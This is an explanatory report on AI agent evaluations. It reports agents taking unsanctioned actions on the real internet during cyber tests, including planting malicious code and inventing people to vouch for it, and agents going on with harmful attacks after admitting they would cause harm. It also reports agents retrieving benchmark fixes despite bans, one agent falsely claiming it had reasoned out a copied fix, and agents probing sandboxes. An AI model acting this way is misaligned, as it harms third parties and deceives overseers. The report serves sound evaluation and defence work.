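A week after publishing that analysis, AISI found a more serious case. Between 25 and 28 July, it had run seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

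Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such action in a total of 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 20% of runs would still have a 13% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine.

The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left messages, accounts and instructions in public for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to remove what earlier agents left before treating each run as independent.

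AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a simulation where it could mount a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. The model continued from a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

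The three AISI studies gave the agents different freedoms and different rules:

| Study | Internet access | Developers' cyber classifiers | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of shortcuts | Open in at least some runs | Not stated | Defined scope and explicit prohibitions |
| 122 runs in July | Open | Off | No specific ban on acting online or deceiving people |
| GPT-6 Astra simulation | None, only simulated targets | Off | One version limited the scope to listed local systems |

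Cyber classifiers are filters that developers run alongside a model to block dangerous activity. Testers switch them off to find out what the model itself can and will do. The 29.2% figure therefore comes from Astra running without a safeguard that the public version has.

### From these set-ups to ordinary use

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was not at all surprised that agents attacked real targets when AISI had given them internet access and disabled the classifiers. Those conditions made the July actions possible. They don't explain why an agent would choose to deceive a stranger, because a classifier blocks a model's actions but doesn't give the model its aims. Most of the 122 runs also went as intended under the same conditions.

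Unclear rules are a better excuse for some of the July runs. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit what they did online, and misconfigured prompts led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its intended scope. But when AISI rewrote the prompt in the Astra simulation to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, the model still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Clearer rules may reduce this behaviour, but they did not eliminate it for Astra, or for GPT-5 in *ImpossibleBench*.

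Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor would presumably have refused. The 29.2% figure therefore applies most directly to agents that work with no human available to answer them.

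The figure is also not a rate per ordinary task, since the runs began after a series of failures, when an agent has most reason to look for another route. In Anthropic's own analysis of the July incident, the replays also began at a chosen point in the transcript. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Mythos 5 took some unsanctioned action in about 21% of the original runs. The replays are good for comparing models at a dangerous moment, but estimating the rate in ordinary use would also require knowing how often that moment occurs.

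This may be why AISI's result and OpenAI's own assessment lead to different conclusions. OpenAI says its alignment evaluations show that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A model could break fewer rules across thousands of routine tasks and still be more dangerous in a rare, difficult one. Astra is also better at hacking, so some of the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may reflect a greater ability to finish an attack rather than a greater willingness to start one. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted the independent findings, although the system card includes them.

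Impossible tasks also occur outside these experiments. Some ordinary benchmark tasks have tests that reject every reasonable reading of the assignment, and AISI twice unintentionally set tasks that were impossible or appeared so to the agent. Developers also write incorrect tests. An agent that maintains software for months will probably encounter a few, with edit access to the test files and a user who wants every test to pass. *ImpossibleBench* is closer to that situation than the cyber simulations are, because it asks for ordinary repairs to real projects rather than hacking.

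### Whether the agent recognises a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it concludes that nothing it does is real. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers it the main limitation of the Astra results. The AI publication Transformer describes Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated, which casts doubt on the good results in OpenAI's alignment tests.

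The easiest way to measure whether an agent recognises a test is to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on a related habit, "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Searching the reasoning misses any recognition that the model does not write down. OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their reasoning when instructed to, so a lack of such remarks is weak evidence that a model believed its environment was real. The system card warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

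An agent's written reasoning can be ambiguous even when it mentions whether the environment is real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* recounts that, in the July incident, the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably real. It still seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise.

A stronger method is to change what the agent is told about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. In October, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier actions and repeatedly edited the summary to describe the target as a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. When AISI asked whether continuing would be harmful, the model often answered yes but continued anyway.

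AISI calls this motivated reasoning, partly because the model wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated but never that simulated targets were real. A model that simply expected to be in a test would make the same mistakes. It would also have some reason to distrust what a prompt says about its surroundings, because in four earlier incidents Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access while unintentionally connecting it to the open internet. The more worrying finding is that Mythos 5 agreed that an attack would cause harm and carried it out anyway, which distrust does not explain.

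Evaluators can also make the test harder to recognise. In April, AISI tested whether four models working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. The website Nexairi reports that the models could not reliably tell the scenarios from real use, and that AISI confirmed no instances of sabotage. This result is more informative than it would be from an obvious test, but some of the models often refused the work, which left fewer chances to observe sabotage.

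Small traces can reveal that a task is a test. The same month, AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform to study what it could learn there. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An evaluator can run the same check before the real test by asking an agent in the sandbox who built the environment and why.

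## Solutions seen in training

An agent can follow every rule and still get an undeserved pass because its model was trained on the task or its solution. Researchers call this training contamination. Evaluators can look for signs of it in the model's output or choose tasks that are unlikely to be in the training data.

### How solutions get into training data

Most coding benchmarks take their tasks from public projects, so the solutions are online before the benchmark exists. A project's repository contains the corrected code, its pull requests show each change and the discussion around it, and its release notes describe the change in plain English. OpenAI says many language model developers train on the repositories SWE-bench draws from.

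Publishing a benchmark creates more copies that a model may see in training. SWE-bench has been online since the end of 2023, so any later model may have seen it, according to SWE-rebench, a project that keeps collecting new tasks. SWE-rebench's own tasks spread in the same way, since 860 of them are on a public hub, each with a ready-made environment (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). Some evaluators also publish transcripts. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, released every command, code change and verdict from the first two rounds of their benchmark. These records let readers check the results, but a transcript of a successful attempt also contains a working solution.

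Some training on benchmark-like tasks is deliberate. *SWE-rebench* offers more than 21,000 of its tasks for training agents. The same software collects these tasks and the ones in next month's test, so a model can train on problems gathered in the same way as the test without having seen the test itself.

A model can benefit without remembering a whole patch, because one remembered line from the release notes can supply a detail that the hidden tests require and the assignment omits. The `edit_only` parameter in one Django task is an example. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including this one. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 inferred that the repository might date from just before Django added the parameter, and it decided to add the parameter because the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

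### OpenAI's probe

To see how widespread such memories were, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. The procedure, published in February 2026, had five steps:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, so it knew what a correct recollection would look like.
2. It questioned the target model over as many as 15 turns. It could change the target's system prompt, the question and the prefill, which is a set of opening words for the target's reply.
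3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the target had revealed, on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could adapt its next question accordingly.
4. When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked too much of the answer in its questions.
5. OpenAI reviewed the strong examples by hand before publishing them.

The leak check is necessary because GPT-5 has the answer when it writes the questions. If its questions named the function and described the change, a capable model could write the patch without having memorised it.

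The clearest published example is django-11099, a bug that let usernames end with a line break. GPT-5 prompted Gemini with the task's identifier and a request for the description and patch word for word. Gemini's reply named the right file and changed exactly the lines that the gold patch changes, replacing the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$` with `^[\w.@+-]+\Z` in both of the classes that needed fixing.

GPT-5.2's patch for django-11451 differs from the gold patch, although OpenAI describes it as an exact match. The gold patch stops Django from querying its database when a login has no username or password. GPT-5.2 wrote the right two lines but put them before the code that looks for the username under another name, whereas the gold patch puts them after it. In that position, the lines could lock out users of a site that identifies people by email address. The example is good evidence of exposure,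 but the remembered patch might well have failed the task.

OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It did not publish what share of tasks was affected or how many points exposure added to any score. The severity ratings can't supply these figures. A model may recite the patch for an easy bug that it would have fixed anyway, or solve a task only because it partly remembers one parameter name. A model that reveals nothing in 15 turns may still use what it learned when it sees the real code. OpenAI acknowledges that the three models probably differ in capability, so the probe is a poor way to rank developers by how contaminated their models are.

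### Other signs of memory

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts split each SWE-bench Verified issue into pieces and showed them to the model one round at a time, from the vaguest to the most specific. After each round, they checked whether the model's answer contained details they had not yet revealed. For every model, they found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% the model recalled specific parts of the patch or the tests.

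The 18% figure is more convincing because the higher one appears to include answers that only named the right file or function, which a model that knows Django well could often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study by Liang and colleagues, in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time in the benchmark's repositories and up to 53% of the time elsewhere. If a model can name so many files outside the benchmark, a correct file name is weak evidence that it remembers a particular task.

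*Cross-Context Verification* proposes giving a model the same task in several separate sessions. A memorised solution should come out the same each time, while solutions the model works out should vary. The method is more useful for large changes than for small ones, because a simple bug may have only one obvious fix.

Evaluators can also compare passing patches with the gold patch. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for refactoring and test-writing tasks and found much less overlap than memorisation would produce, though it says this doesn't rule out contamination. A similarity check would miss a model that remembered only `edit_only` and wrote the rest itself. It can also raise false alarms when the issue already contains the fix. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues in which this was true of about a third of successful patches.

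According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses a Claude model to compare each patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that it came from memory. Copied code and distinctive comments count as evidence, but overlap that any competent programmer would produce does not. *SWE Atlas* reports that Anthropic left the flagged tasks out of Claude Opus 4.7's headline scores. Patches that closely match the gold patch nearly always pass, so this filter removes mostly passes, including any honest ones that the auditing model misjudged. A fair comparison therefore has to remove the same tasks for every model.

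### Keeping tasks out of training data

The easiest way to prevent contamination is for the publisher to put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every benchmark file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. This works only if developers run the search and people who copy the tasks keep the string. A password-protected archive depends less on cooperation because web crawlers cannot read it, but it stops working if someone opens it and posts the contents. OpenAI recommends both measures. Neither helps when a solution is already in a public repository, because they protect only the benchmark's own files.

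For the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, Scale Labs chose projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. It expects these licences to discourage companies from training proprietary models on the code. But a licence cannot block a crawler, and OpenAI's probe found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro. The cases were rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. The licences may be part of the reason, but SWE-Bench Pro is also newer, and its patches average 107 lines, which makes them harder to reproduce from memory.

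Private repositories are a stronger barrier. SWE-Bench Pro includes 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that belong to startups. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Scale Labs says the private score is a more realistic measure of how well the models generalise. That may be true, but the private scores could also be lower because the tasks are harder, and these results don't show which explanation is right. GPT-5's drop was 3.3 points larger than Opus 4.1's, but with so few private tasks, that difference could easily be chance.

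Private code also loses some of its protection when the evaluator tests a model on it. Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so the evaluator has to send the code there. The code's secrecy then depends on the developer not keeping it or training on it.

Another option is to keep the task list secret but draw the tasks from public code. *SWE-bench-secret* (Kio, 2024) uses 457 tasks from three popular public repositories. Developers submit their agents, and the evaluator runs them and returns logs with identifying names removed, though Kio does not claim that this makes the repositories impossible to identify. Keeping the list secret stops developers from tuning an agent to it, but a model may already have learned the fixes from the repositories.

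### Tasks newer than the model

A model should not have memorised a fix written after its training data was collected, so SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live keep gathering recent issues from GitHub. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes running every model five times in the same simple harness, so that differences between harnesses do not obscure differences between models.

The February 2026 batch has 57 tasks from 46 repositories. On the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard in early May, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. The top nine models were within five points of each other, so a different set of 57 tasks could easily have changed their order.

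SWE-rebench marks a model's results as possibly contaminated if any of the tasks are older than the model's release. This rule is cautious, since developers stop collecting training data some time before a release, but it also means that a batch of tasks is soon too old for testing new models. GPT-5.4, for example, came out in March, after all the tasks in the February batch. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports a later batch of 110 tasks from March, April and part of May, which is already too old to rule out contamination in models released this autumn.

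SWE-bench-Live (2025) had 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories in June 2025, with monthly additions planned. It has since added collections for Windows and several programming languages. The 2025 tasks are no longer new to a model trained in 2026, so a buyer can learn more from a score on the latest additions than from a score on the full collection. Even a recent task can have an older solution, for example if a project adopts a fix that another project published earlier.

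Scores on refreshed benchmarks are also hard to compare over time. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on SWE-rebench's January batch and 58.5% on the February one. Besides changing the tasks, SWE-rebench had removed an 80-step limit, dropped worked examples from the prompt and started giving agents the names of some functions that the tests call. The 20-point rise is therefore very weak evidence about the model's ability.

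### Rewritten and newly written tasks

Evaluators can disguise old bugs instead of waiting for new ones. Chen and colleagues did this with SWE-bench Verified by rewording the issues, renaming the projects' files, classes and functions, reordering the code within files, and rewriting the code near each bug so that it looked different but behaved the same. Renaming might turn Django's `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`, for example. After reordering or rewriting code, they ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and that nothing else had broken.

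| Model | Original tasks | Issue reworded | Names changed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | 42.3% |

The Gemini scores cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, which may be why Gemini's drop is the largest. For the other models, rewording the issue made little or no difference, while new names lowered scores by six or seven points. Paraphrasing the issues without changing the repositories therefore probably removes very little of the advantage of having seen the solutions in training.

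The disguise might just make the tasks harder, since a misleading class name would slow anyone down. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation only weakly, because the disguise had reduced GPT-5.4-mini's passes on SWE-bench Verified by about a quarter, and the same proportional drop here would have been fewer than five tasks.

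Some of the lost points may also reflect useful knowledge. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, but submitted the same patch both times. Disguising the names removes some of the agent's memory of the fix for one old bug, which is no real advantage to users. It also removes some of its knowledge of where Django keeps its code, which is useful to someone who wants help with Django.

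Newly written tasks avoid this problem because no solution exists until someone writes one for the benchmark. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 100 change requests for codebases they knew, and barred them from using bugs already fixed in public. They published 24 tasks and kept 76 private. They also compared every task with almost 500,000 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates.

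Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. These scores include partial credit, and Opus 5.5 earned full marks in only 26.6% of its runs. By contrast, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists the older Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% on that benchmark. Vals AI says it no longer tests new models on it because scores have reached the ceiling. Contamination cannot explain the whole gap between the two benchmarks, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for current models, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

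Creating new tasks takes a lot of work, and only 17 of the 39 engineers who contributed to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* had tasks in the final set. Vrdoljak and colleagues expect the 24 published tasks to end up in training data, and they acknowledge that models have probably seen the repositories already. They work for Toptal, which supplied the engineers, so independent results on the private tasks would be valuable.

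An easier compromise is to write new tests for existing programs. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* has 50 private tasks in which an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it can't read. Vetto concedes that some of the original programs may have been in the models' training data, but argues that a model that has seen the code can't necessarily retrieve it from the program's behaviour alone. This is plausible for a large program, but new tests can't rule out that a model is recalling the original code.

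### Estimating the inflation

Models usually score lower on new tasks than on old ones. They may have seen solutions to the old tasks in training, but the new tasks may also be harder. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and only 17.3% of the fresh tasks, and memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole drop of roughly 30 points. Testing a reference model that could not have seen either set can help separate the effects of memorisation and difficulty.

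Suppose a model scores 80% on old tasks and 60% on new ones. A reference model, trained before either set existed, scores 50% and 42%. The reference has no memory of the solutions, so its eight-point drop measures the extra difficulty. Subtracting this from the first model's 20-point drop leaves the estimated inflation:

(80 − 60) − (50 − 42) = 12 points

By this estimate, the model would have scored 68% on the old tasks if it had never seen them.

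The calculation assumes the dates are right. If the model has also seen some of the new tasks, its 60% is inflated and the 12-point estimate is too low. The estimate is also too low if the reference model has seen some of the old tasks, because part of its eight-point drop then reflects memorised solutions to those tasks rather than the greater difficulty of the new ones.

SWE-bench Verified has hardly any suitable reference models, because its fixes were public before the benchmark appeared in 2023 and models from before then could barely work as coding agents. It is more practical to take the old tasks from the period between the training cutoffs of the reference model and the model being tested. Refreshed benchmarks provide the task dates needed for this but often lack scores for a reference model. SWE-rebench's February table, for example, has no scores for older models such as GPT-4.1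 or Claude Sonnet 3.5.

The method also assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points. They might instead lower both scores by the same proportion. The reference model's score on the new tasks is 84% of its score on the old ones. If the same ratio applied to the other model, it would have scored about 71% on the old tasks without exposure, and the inflation would be about 9 points.

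Even without contamination, models' scores do not always change by the same amount between batches. Kimi K2.5 gained 20.6 points between SWE-rebench's January and February batches, while Kimi K2 Thinking gained only 13.6. With K2.5 as the reference, the formula would estimate that K2 Thinking's January score was inflated by seven points. But K2 Thinking was on the leaderboard by mid-January, so it can hardly have trained on many of that month's tasks. Using several reference models would show how much the estimate depends on the choice of reference.

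A similar problem arises if the tested model can solve nearly everything in both sets. The extra difficulty then lowers its score very little, so subtracting eight points for it would hide some of the inflation. SWE-bench Verified is a bad choice for the old set because scores on it have reached 97%. The harness must also stay the same, and flawed tests should be equally common in both sets, since a test that rejects correct code lowers a score for reasons unrelated to memory.

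Even if all these assumptions hold, the estimate combines the random error of four scores. With 200 tasks in each set and independent errors, its standard error would be about seven points. The error is probably somewhat smaller because both models attempt the same tasks, but an estimate of 12 points would still be far from conclusive.

Disguised tasks provide a rough check without a reference model. Disguising SWE-bench Verified lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 11 points, which leaves 18 of the 30-point gap between old and fresh tasks. Those 18 points probably reflect both a difference in difficulty and some remaining benefit from having seen the old tasks, because a model that recognises a bug despite the new names can still remember how to fix it.

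## Solutions found during the run

An agent can get an undeserved pass on a task it has never seen by finding an existing solution during the run. This is run-time contamination, which CAISI calls solution contamination. Evaluators can do more about it than about what a model has memorised, because they control the environment and the network the agent can reach.

### Where agents find the answer

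The quickest way for an agent to find the solution is to look in the repository's own history. Evaluators usually build a task by cloning the whole project and moving it back to the commit before the fix, which leaves the later commits in the copy. With two commands, an agent can search them for words from the issue and print the fix. Deleting the later branches does not remove the commits. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that Git keeps them until a later clean-up, and an agent can still list commits that no branch points to.

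Poolside, which develops coding models, noticed this route when one of its models jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend of training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that agents turned to GitHub after Poolside removed the later history. When Poolside blocked GitHub too, the agents tried package registries, web archives and the code host Bitbucket, though not always successfully.

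Agents can find solutions in package registries because a library's next release contains the fix. In tests by CAISI, OpenAI's o3 installed the latest version of a library and read the corrected code.

The web also has copies of the benchmarks themselves. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, saw one agent find a mirror of SWE-bench with the gold patch and the hidden tests. Encoding the answers may not protect them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a public benchmark, and looked for the answer key online. It recovered answers in two runs and failed in 16.

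Finally, the answer may already be in the workspace. CAISI accidentally left the solution to a hacking challenge in a configuration file, and agents found it. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a similar case from the security company Endor Labs. The task was to repair Mako, a Python library, and the prompt banned every method of recovering an existing fix. Claude Opus 4.8 looked in `.tox`, a folder of packages installed for testing, and found a corrected copy of Mako. It wrote that this confirmed a solution it had reasoned out independently, although the transcript contains no earlier draft. It then reproduced the code character for character.

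A program left in the environment can prompt an agent to search for the solution, even if the program doesn't contain it. Cursor ran a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool. The agent could not reproduce the bug because the installed copy of jq was newer than the fix. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem, which pushed it towards looking for the solution.

An agent can still use any of these routes when the task is newer than the model. A fix that a project accepted yesterday cannot be in the training data, but the evaluator builds the task from that fix, so the fix is already online when the run starts.

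Private code has the same weakness if the agent can reach the company's repository. Superconductor, which sells a workspace for coding agents, tested agents on ten of its own pull requests. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, reports that an agent retrieved the real solution in 49 of 339 runs and reused it directly in 32 of those. Grok 4.5, working in Cursor at its highest effort setting, fell from first to eighth place after Superconductor closed the routes to the solutions and repeated the runs.

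New tasks help much more if nobody has solved them in public. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested three open models with network access on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses 300 past issues, the agents successfully used a found or remembered solution in 44–79% of runs. On DeepSWE, which has 113 original tasks, they succeeded in 6–17% of runs, although they tried in more than half the runs on both benchmarks.

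### Counts from three audits

CAISI searched its old evaluation logs with a transcript-review tool, and people then checked the successful cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with an answer from the web, one in which o3 did, and none for the other models. The number of attempts per challenge varied between models, so these counts do not give comparable rates.

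CAISI ran each of five models once on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It found two passes in which o3 had read a newer version of the code. Counting them as failures would lower o3's score by only 0.4 points. It found no such passes for the other four models. Claude Opus 4 opened some later commits, but none contained the solution to its task. The models date from 2025, and CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases.

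Endor Labs confirmed 182 cases of cheating on its security benchmark. Of these, 137 involved fixes the model had memorised, 39 involved Git history or the web, and six involved files in the workspace. Claude Code with two older models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, accounted for 35 of the 39 cases involving Git history or the web. Compagna thinks stricter prompts have made newer models less likely to use either source.

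Cursor found that looking up the fix was far more common on SWE-Bench Pro. It had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without telling the auditor which runs had passed. The auditor concluded that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. By the auditor's count, the agent found the fix online in 57% of all runs and in the Git history in 9%.

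Cursor then sealed the history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

### Why the retrieval rate is not the inflation

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fixes for about 63% of the tasks it solved, which accounted for about 54.9 points of its original 87.1% score. If it could not have solved any of those tasks itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only 14.1 points, to 73.0%, so Opus could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

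Suppose the original score is S, the share of passes with a retrieved fix is r, and the agent could have solved a share q of those tasks on its own. The inflation is then

S × r × (1 − q)

Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% (S) and retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes (r). Retrieval inflated its score by 14.1 points, which implies that it could have solved about 74% of those tasks itself (q). A much lower retrieval rate can inflate a score almost as much. An agent that scores 80% and retrieves the fix in only 15% of its passes has an inflation of 12 points if it could not have solved any of those tasks itself.

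The results from Ludwig and colleagues show the same gap between retrieval and inflation. The first row below is Cursor's test on SWE-Bench Pro, and the others are from SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model | Score with open access | Runs that passed with a found fix | Score without those runs | Actual score with access restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 54.9% | 32.2% | 73.0% |
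| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 72.1% | 17.5% | 76.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 63.9% | 23.8% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 35.7% | 44.9% | 71.2% |

For the last three models, the "found" fixes include some that the agent remembered from training. Blocking network access does not remove these, so even the last column does not measure problem-solving alone.

Restricting access can also remove legitimate help. Cursor's controls hid old commits, which developers read to learn why code is the way it is, and blocked almost the whole web, including documentation. Any points the agents lost because they lacked this information should not be counted as score inflation.

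Two results suggest that this loss is small. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro under the same controls. Ludwig and colleagues also told agents to write original solutions and compared their scores with the network open and closed. On SWE-bench Multilingual, closing the network changed the three models' scores by −0.3, −0.3 and +2.1 points. But Opus 4.8 may make better use of documentation than these models, so losing access to it could still explain some of the 14.1-point drop.

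Cursor may also not have blocked every way for agents to find existing fixes. It calls its network restriction a best-effort control, and agents could still reach package registries. If those registries offered current releases, agents could have found some fixes there, and the true inflation would be higher.

Cursor's commercial interests are mixed. Its Composer competes with Claude, and it recommends private benchmarks such as its own CursorBench. But it also reported that Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, 20.7 points, which is unlikely to help sales.

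Looking up solutions can change which model looks better. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.4 both scored about 79% in Cursor's standard harness, but in the strict one Composer 2.5 scored 71.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.2%. The prompt also affects the size of these gaps. The model tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

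Removing the solution does not stop agents from looking for it. Gui tested eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. The 20 tasks came from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui chose tasks whose results varied between attempts, and ran each model three times per task. The agents could read the code but not change it. They had no network access, and Gui had removed all later commits.

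The agents usually began honestly and started searching when they got stuck. Gui sorts what they did into three levels of severity:

- Low: looking for later commits through branches or the project's online repository.
- High: searching Git's internal storage for commits that no branch points to.
- Critical: searching the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox.

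While working on a Linux networking bug, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository's storage. It looked for orphaned commits, tried to reach kernel.org and searched the package caches, then stopped searching and wrote its own plan.

Gui gives no overall rate, but the published grid of models and tasks supports a partial count. This count covers nine of the last ten tasks and excludes a build problem, because inspecting installed packages is ordinary work there. The grid lists suspicious commands in 35 of the 72 combinations of model and task. The two MiniMax models each searched on eight of the nine tasks, while Kimi K2.7 searched on none. Each combination covers three runs, so the share of individual runs with a search is probably lower. No model searched on two small tasks out of the full 20, correcting an email address and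 adding a file-type label.

Some of these commands may have been innocent. Gui counts listing `/usr/include` as critical, but a programmer might do that for honest reasons, since Linux keeps files there that C programs need.

Opus 4.8 did nothing suspicious outside the build task, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have this problem. That is hard to reconcile with Cursor's audit, in which the same model retrieved fixes in most of its runs. Gui's agents worked offline, could only write a plan and had different instructions. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results, so a good result in one harness is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in another.

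Gui believes the models learned to search for answers during training, in environments that leaked them. The study did not examine the models' training, but the sudden rise in Poolside's score shows how training could encourage this behaviour.

The models that Ludwig and colleagues tested also kept trying to find or recall solutions when the network was closed. On SWE-bench Multilingual, they did so in 59–91% of runs, compared with 61–90% when it was open. They successfully used remembered code more often with the network closed; for Qwen, the rate rose from 20.7% to 33.9% of runs. An instruction to write an original solution, with a list of forbidden sources, cut attempts to 9–14%. Such instructions are easy to add and worth including, but the Mako case shows that an agent may ignore them.

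### Controls and how to test them

An evaluator can close most of these routes with five controls and use planted markers to detect agents that still go looking:

| Control | What it does | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| One-commit repository | Presents the starting code as a single commit with no other history | Ask Git for the fix's commit identifier, then search all stored objects for a distinctive line from the gold patch |
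| Dated package mirror | Offers only package versions that existed on the task's starting date | Request the project's newest release, which should fail, and an old dependency, which should install |
| Network allowlist | Blocks every address that is not on a short list | From inside the sandbox, try the page with the fix, a benchmark mirror, a web archive and a numerical internet address |
| No provider-side search | Turns off search tools that run on the model developer's servers | Ask about yesterday's news, and ask the agent to open a page on a server whose visits the evaluator can see |
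| Workspace scan | Searches the disk for other copies of the corrected code | Hide the fix in a nested folder and in a compressed file, and check that the scan finds both |
| Planted marker | Puts a unique string inside a fake solution | Open the fake solution with a script, which should raise an alarm, then run honest work, which should not |

Cursor deletes the `.git` folder, creates a new repository with a single commit, and restores the original history only for grading. Superconductor keeps the commits up to the starting point and deletes everything later, including Git's records of where branches used to point. This lets the agent consult the project's past, but leaves more places where a later commit could remain. After the change, Superconductor searched the new logs for the identifiers of the real fixes and found none.

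Evaluators need to test the exact environment image they run. SWE-bench had removed later history from its images, but Cursor was still using older copies. Adams and colleagues found that SWE-bench Multilingual had removed other branches but kept tags, which can also lead to the solution. Some projects work out their version number from Git tags, so evaluators should also check that the gold patch still passes after they remove the tags.

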